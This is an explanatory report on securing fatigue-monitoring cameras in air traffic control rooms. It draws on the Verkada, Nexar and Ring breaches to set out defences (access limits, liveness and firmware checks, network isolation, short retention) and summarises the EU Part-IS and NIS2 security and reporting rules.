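A camera facing a controller also films whatever is behind them, so its footage may show other consoles, written procedures and how many people are on duty. Purpose-built infrared cameras reveal less of this than ordinary colour webcams because they rely on their own lamps, which light the background weakly. A wall three times as far from the lamps as the controller's face gets about a ninth as much light. A filter that admits only the lamps' wavelength also makes most computer screens look dark, because screens emit little near-infrared light.

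Someone who combined a few months of fatigue scores with the roster could work out when a unit is weakest, for example when one tired controller works alone with no relief available. Removing names would protect the controllers' privacy but would not hide these periods, because team totals show them just as well.

### The Verkada breach

No one seems to have published a case of an intruder breaking into a control room's fatigue cameras. The closest well-documented case involves Verkada, a California company whose customers view their workplace cameras through its web platform. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) sets out the government's allegations, which Verkada settled before a court ruled on them.

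On 8 March 2021, an intruder exploited a flaw in Verkada's customer-support server and took over a support account with full administrator rights. The account gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The intruder opened thousands of them, some for more than 90 minutes, and saw patients in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners in their cells. They also copied floor plans, Wi-Fi credentials and audit logs, and ran commands on customers' cameras. Verkada learned of the breach only when a news outlet, tipped off by the intruder, asked for comment.

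Verkada said the intruder had accessed the cameras of 97 of its 6,000 customers, according to SecurityWeek. The stolen account could have given access to many more customers' cameras.

Three months earlier, another intruder had got into a server that Verkada used to build firmware, the software that runs on its cameras. Verkada did not notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon, which hosted its data, flagged the activity. Because logs were missing, investigators could not tell whether the intruder had taken any data.

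The settlement requires Verkada to run a security programme and undergo regular outside assessments, according to the US Department of Justice. Verkada also had to pay $2.95 million, but the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, says this penalty was for marketing emails, so the case gives little indication of the fines a camera breach would bring.

### More recent breaches

In-vehicle cameras have had similar problems. A breach at the dashcam company Nexar was reported in early September 2025, according to Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* (2025). The recordings described in 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into ‘Virtual CCTV Cameras.’ Then Hackers Got In* include a parent soothing a baby and a driver who appears to be approaching CIA headquarters.

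Every Nexar dashcam contained a key for uploading its own recordings, but the key also gave access to everyone else's. A hacker told 404 Media that the database held more than 130 terabytes. Nexar fixed the fault after the journalists contacted it. A fatigue camera should have credentials that work only for that camera and allow it only to send data.

Processing video locally prevents a single break-in at the camera maker from exposing every customer, but it does not help if all the cameras share a weakness. *Inside Operation CameraSwarm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one actor compromised more than 14,000 Dahua cameras in Ukraine and Russia, most of them without needing a password. South Korean police arrested four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). Most reports call them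 home cameras, but some were in businesses and hospitals.

Locally stored images can also be stolen. Hackers extracted 1.6 million images from one stolen Flock Safety licence-plate camera, according to *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026), although an expert said that they had not breached the company's cloud. A fatigue camera that saved every frame at 30 frames a second would store as many images in less than 15 hours.

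Camera software can also let attackers into the rest of an organisation. In *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress traced several intrusions into business networks in September and October 2026 to a compromised camera-management program. Huntress's analysts found no logs from the program, so they could not determine how the attackers had compromised it.

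### Misuse by people with access

An employee with a valid password can misuse recordings without breaking in. According to a complaint by the FTC, one employee at Ring, which makes home cameras, viewed thousands of recordings of female customers over several months until a colleague noticed. Ring could not determine how many others had done the same, because it had not monitored which videos its staff opened. Outsiders also got into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers, partly by trying passwords stolen elsewhere. In 2023, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

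In a control room, the insider could be a supervisor at the provider who looks up a colleague's alarms out of curiosity, or a support technician at the maker who watches live video without needing to. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would stop many outsiders but not these insiders.

The provider can limit each person's access to what their job requires. A supervisor needs to see current alarms but not last month's, and a technician can diagnose most faults from technical data, without seeing a face. If a technician needs video, the system could require the controller's approval and close the connection after an hour. Everyone also needs their own account, because the log can't show who opened a recording if people share one.

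### Checking that the detector still works

Image-based detectors can produce wrong results if someone alters their input images or tampers with their training examples. The provider therefore needs ways to confirm that the camera is showing a real person, that the software is the approved version, and that the alarm still sounds.

A liveness check tests whether the camera is viewing a living person at that moment. The simplest looks for blinks and raises a warning if it detects none within a set time. If a controller concentrating on a screen blinks 3.5 times a minute at random moments, a one-minute limit would give about 38 false warnings in a six-hour duty. A two-minute limit would give about one, and a three-minute limit about one every 29 duties. A real warning could mean that the camera isn't viewing a living person or that the controller has fallen asleep, so somebody should look at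 the console in either case.

Infrared systems allow a faster check that the video is live. A system that flashes its lamps in step with its cameras, as HIPNOSIS does, could skip a flash at random and confirm that the matching frame is darker. If someone had substituted a recording, that frame would not darken.

To protect the program from tampering, the maker digitally signs each version with a secret key, and the processor checks the signature with the matching public key before it installs or starts the program. The check fails if anyone has changed the program since the maker signed it. Signing does not help if an intruder changes the software before the maker signs it. The break-in at Verkada's firmware server was worrying for this reason, although the complaint does not allege that anyone altered the firmware.

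The provider should therefore test each new version on a fixed set of recordings with known results, stored where the maker cannot change them. If the new version misses eye closures that the old one detected, the provider can refuse the update, whether the cause is tampering or a programming error.

A health check reports when a camera stops providing usable images. Trackers often lose the eyes when a controller looks elsewhere, as they did in the European campaign, so a fault warning after a few seconds without visible eyes would sound constantly. It is better to check separately whether the camera is delivering new, properly lit images and whether the software can find eyes in them. If the images stop, the system should alert a technician immediately. If only the eyes are missing, it can display "not measured" and alert the supervisor after several minutes.

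Alarm counts can reveal faults that these checks miss. The hypothetical detector raises an alarm on 13.9 percent of duties. If duties are independent, a room of 20 controllers has about a 5 percent chance of a whole shift without an alarm and a 0.25 percent chance of two in a row, so two silent shifts would justify an inspection. With only one controller per night, 20 silent nights in a row would be as unlikely as one silent shift in the larger room.

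A direct test is more useful for such a unit. At the start of each shift, the controller could close their eyes for three seconds and confirm that the alarm sounds. This tests everything from the lens to the loudspeaker, but not the system's ability to detect gradual fatigue.

When a check fails, the display should show that nobody is being monitored, and never show that everyone is alert. The console must keep working, and the supervisor should return to measures that don't need the camera, such as planned breaks, a second controller or a prompt after a period without console input. The supervisor can do this only if the provider has kept those measures in place.

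### Protecting the system step by step

The first step is to keep the monitoring system off the traffic-control network by giving it its own cables, processors and supervisor's display. If it needs live traffic data to judge distraction, a one-way link can supply the data. The link has only a transmitter on the traffic side and only a receiver on the monitoring side, so an intruder in the monitoring system cannot send anything back through it.

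The system should also encrypt whatever it sends or stores. Encryption protects the data on a stolen device only if the thief cannot extract the key, so the key should be kept in a tamper-resistant chip or on another machine. Encryption also does not protect against an intruder who has taken over an account that is allowed to decrypt the data, as the Verkada intruder had.

Access logs record who opened, changed or exported something, and when. The system should send them immediately to a separate server where the people in the logs cannot edit them. Someone outside the operations room should review them for suspicious activity, such as a supervisor opening the records of controllers on other shifts.

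Short retention limits how much an intruder can take. If 20 consoles saved video at the rate of the Swedish tower project, three shifts would produce 13.5 terabytes a day. In about ten days, the room would hold as much video as the hacker found at Nexar. Backups can remain after the original files are deleted, so the system could encrypt each day's data with a different key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which would make every copy unreadable.

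Finally, the provider has to check its supplier's security and not rely on advertising. Verkada had advertised "best-in-class" security tools since 2018 but was breached in March 2021. The provider can ask for recent outside test results, a list of people with remote access and a deadline for repairing flaws. It also needs to repeat the checks. Four months after the breach, an outside assessor found another flaw at Verkada that let attackers retrieve other organisations' video.

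### What EU security rules require

The main aviation rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), known as Part-IS. They have applied to air traffic management providers since 22 February 2026, as EASA's *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (2026) confirms. They exempt air navigation providers with a limited certificate and flight information services that operate under a declaration. An authority can also excuse an organisation from most of the requirements if the organisation demonstrates that its activities pose no information-security risk to aviation safety.

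Part-IS requires providers to identify the equipment, systems and data that could be exposed to security risks, assess any risks to aviation safety, and treat the unacceptable ones. It does not mention fatigue cameras, but the assessment should include a camera that helps a supervisor decide who needs relief. It should also include a private alarm if the alarm's processor has any connection to the traffic network.

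The provider must also be able to detect when a system departs from normal performance, trigger a warning, control how the system fails and restore a safe state within a time set in advance. The health checks and fallback described above would be one way to do this for a fatigue monitor. If the provider contracts out security work, it must oversee the contractor, and contractors that could expose it to safety risks must report security events to it.

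The second law is the NIS2 Directive, which sets general network-security rules for important sectors. Its Annex I, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, includes air traffic control operators. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the required measures include access control, plans for keeping services running, encryption where appropriate, and checks on suppliers' security and development practices. The two laws have similar reporting deadlines:

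| Stage | Part-IS | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | As soon as the provider knows | Without undue delay, within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Last report | Once the provider has identified its remedies | Within one month of the 72-hour report |

Part-IS requires a report when an incident or vulnerability may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, so a provider may have to report a serious flaw before anyone exploits it. The provider must also inform the organisation that designed the affected system. NIS2 requires a report when an incident seriously disrupts services, causes serious financial loss or considerably harms other people. A leak of images of controllers' faces might not endanger aircraft, but it could still harm the controllers enough to be reportable under NIS2. Data-protection law has its own duty to report breaches.

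A provider that meets equivalent requirements under the network-security directive, NIS2, also satisfies Part-IS. The regulation still refers to the 2016 directive that NIS2 replaced, but under NIS2 such references now count as references to the new directive.

NIS2 works through national laws, which were due by October 2024. Some are late, and in July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court over the delay, according to The Record. *NIS 2 est enfin arrivé à l'Assemblée* (Marchive, 2026) reports that France's National Assembly began examining its bill only in the autumn. Part-IS is directly binding, so air traffic providers in these countries must follow it anyway.

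The EU is also revising NIS2. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects the EU to adopt the changes in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027. Member states would then have 12 months to implement them.

### Keeping logs while deleting data

Security staff want records kept for a long time because intruders often go unnoticed for weeks. At Verkada, Ring and the companies that Huntress investigated, missing logs left basic questions unanswered. But each record can reveal something about a controller, so controllers want records deleted sooner. Even without video, an access log entry showing that a supervisor opened a controller's file at 4:12 a.m. suggests that the system had raised an alarm about that controller. Logs can also be stolen, as they were at Verkada.

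Part-IS requires providers to keep records of security risks, the measures against them and reported incidents for at least five years. It does not require them to keep routine video or fatigue scores that long. A provider could delete video within seconds and scores after each shift, while keeping a security log that refers to controllers by a code. If it deleted the list linking codes to names after, say, 90 days, investigators could still see that one account had opened 400 files in a night. But they could no longer work out which controllers to notify, so the provider should keep the list longer if it suspects a breach.

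Local processing reduces the conflict. If video never leaves the console and the processor does not save it, there are no recordings to open and so no viewings to log. The security log then needs only technical events, such as restarts, software updates, failed logins and changes to the alarm threshold, which reveal little about anyone's sleep. The console should still send these entries to another machine, because an intruder who controls the processor could erase any log stored on it.
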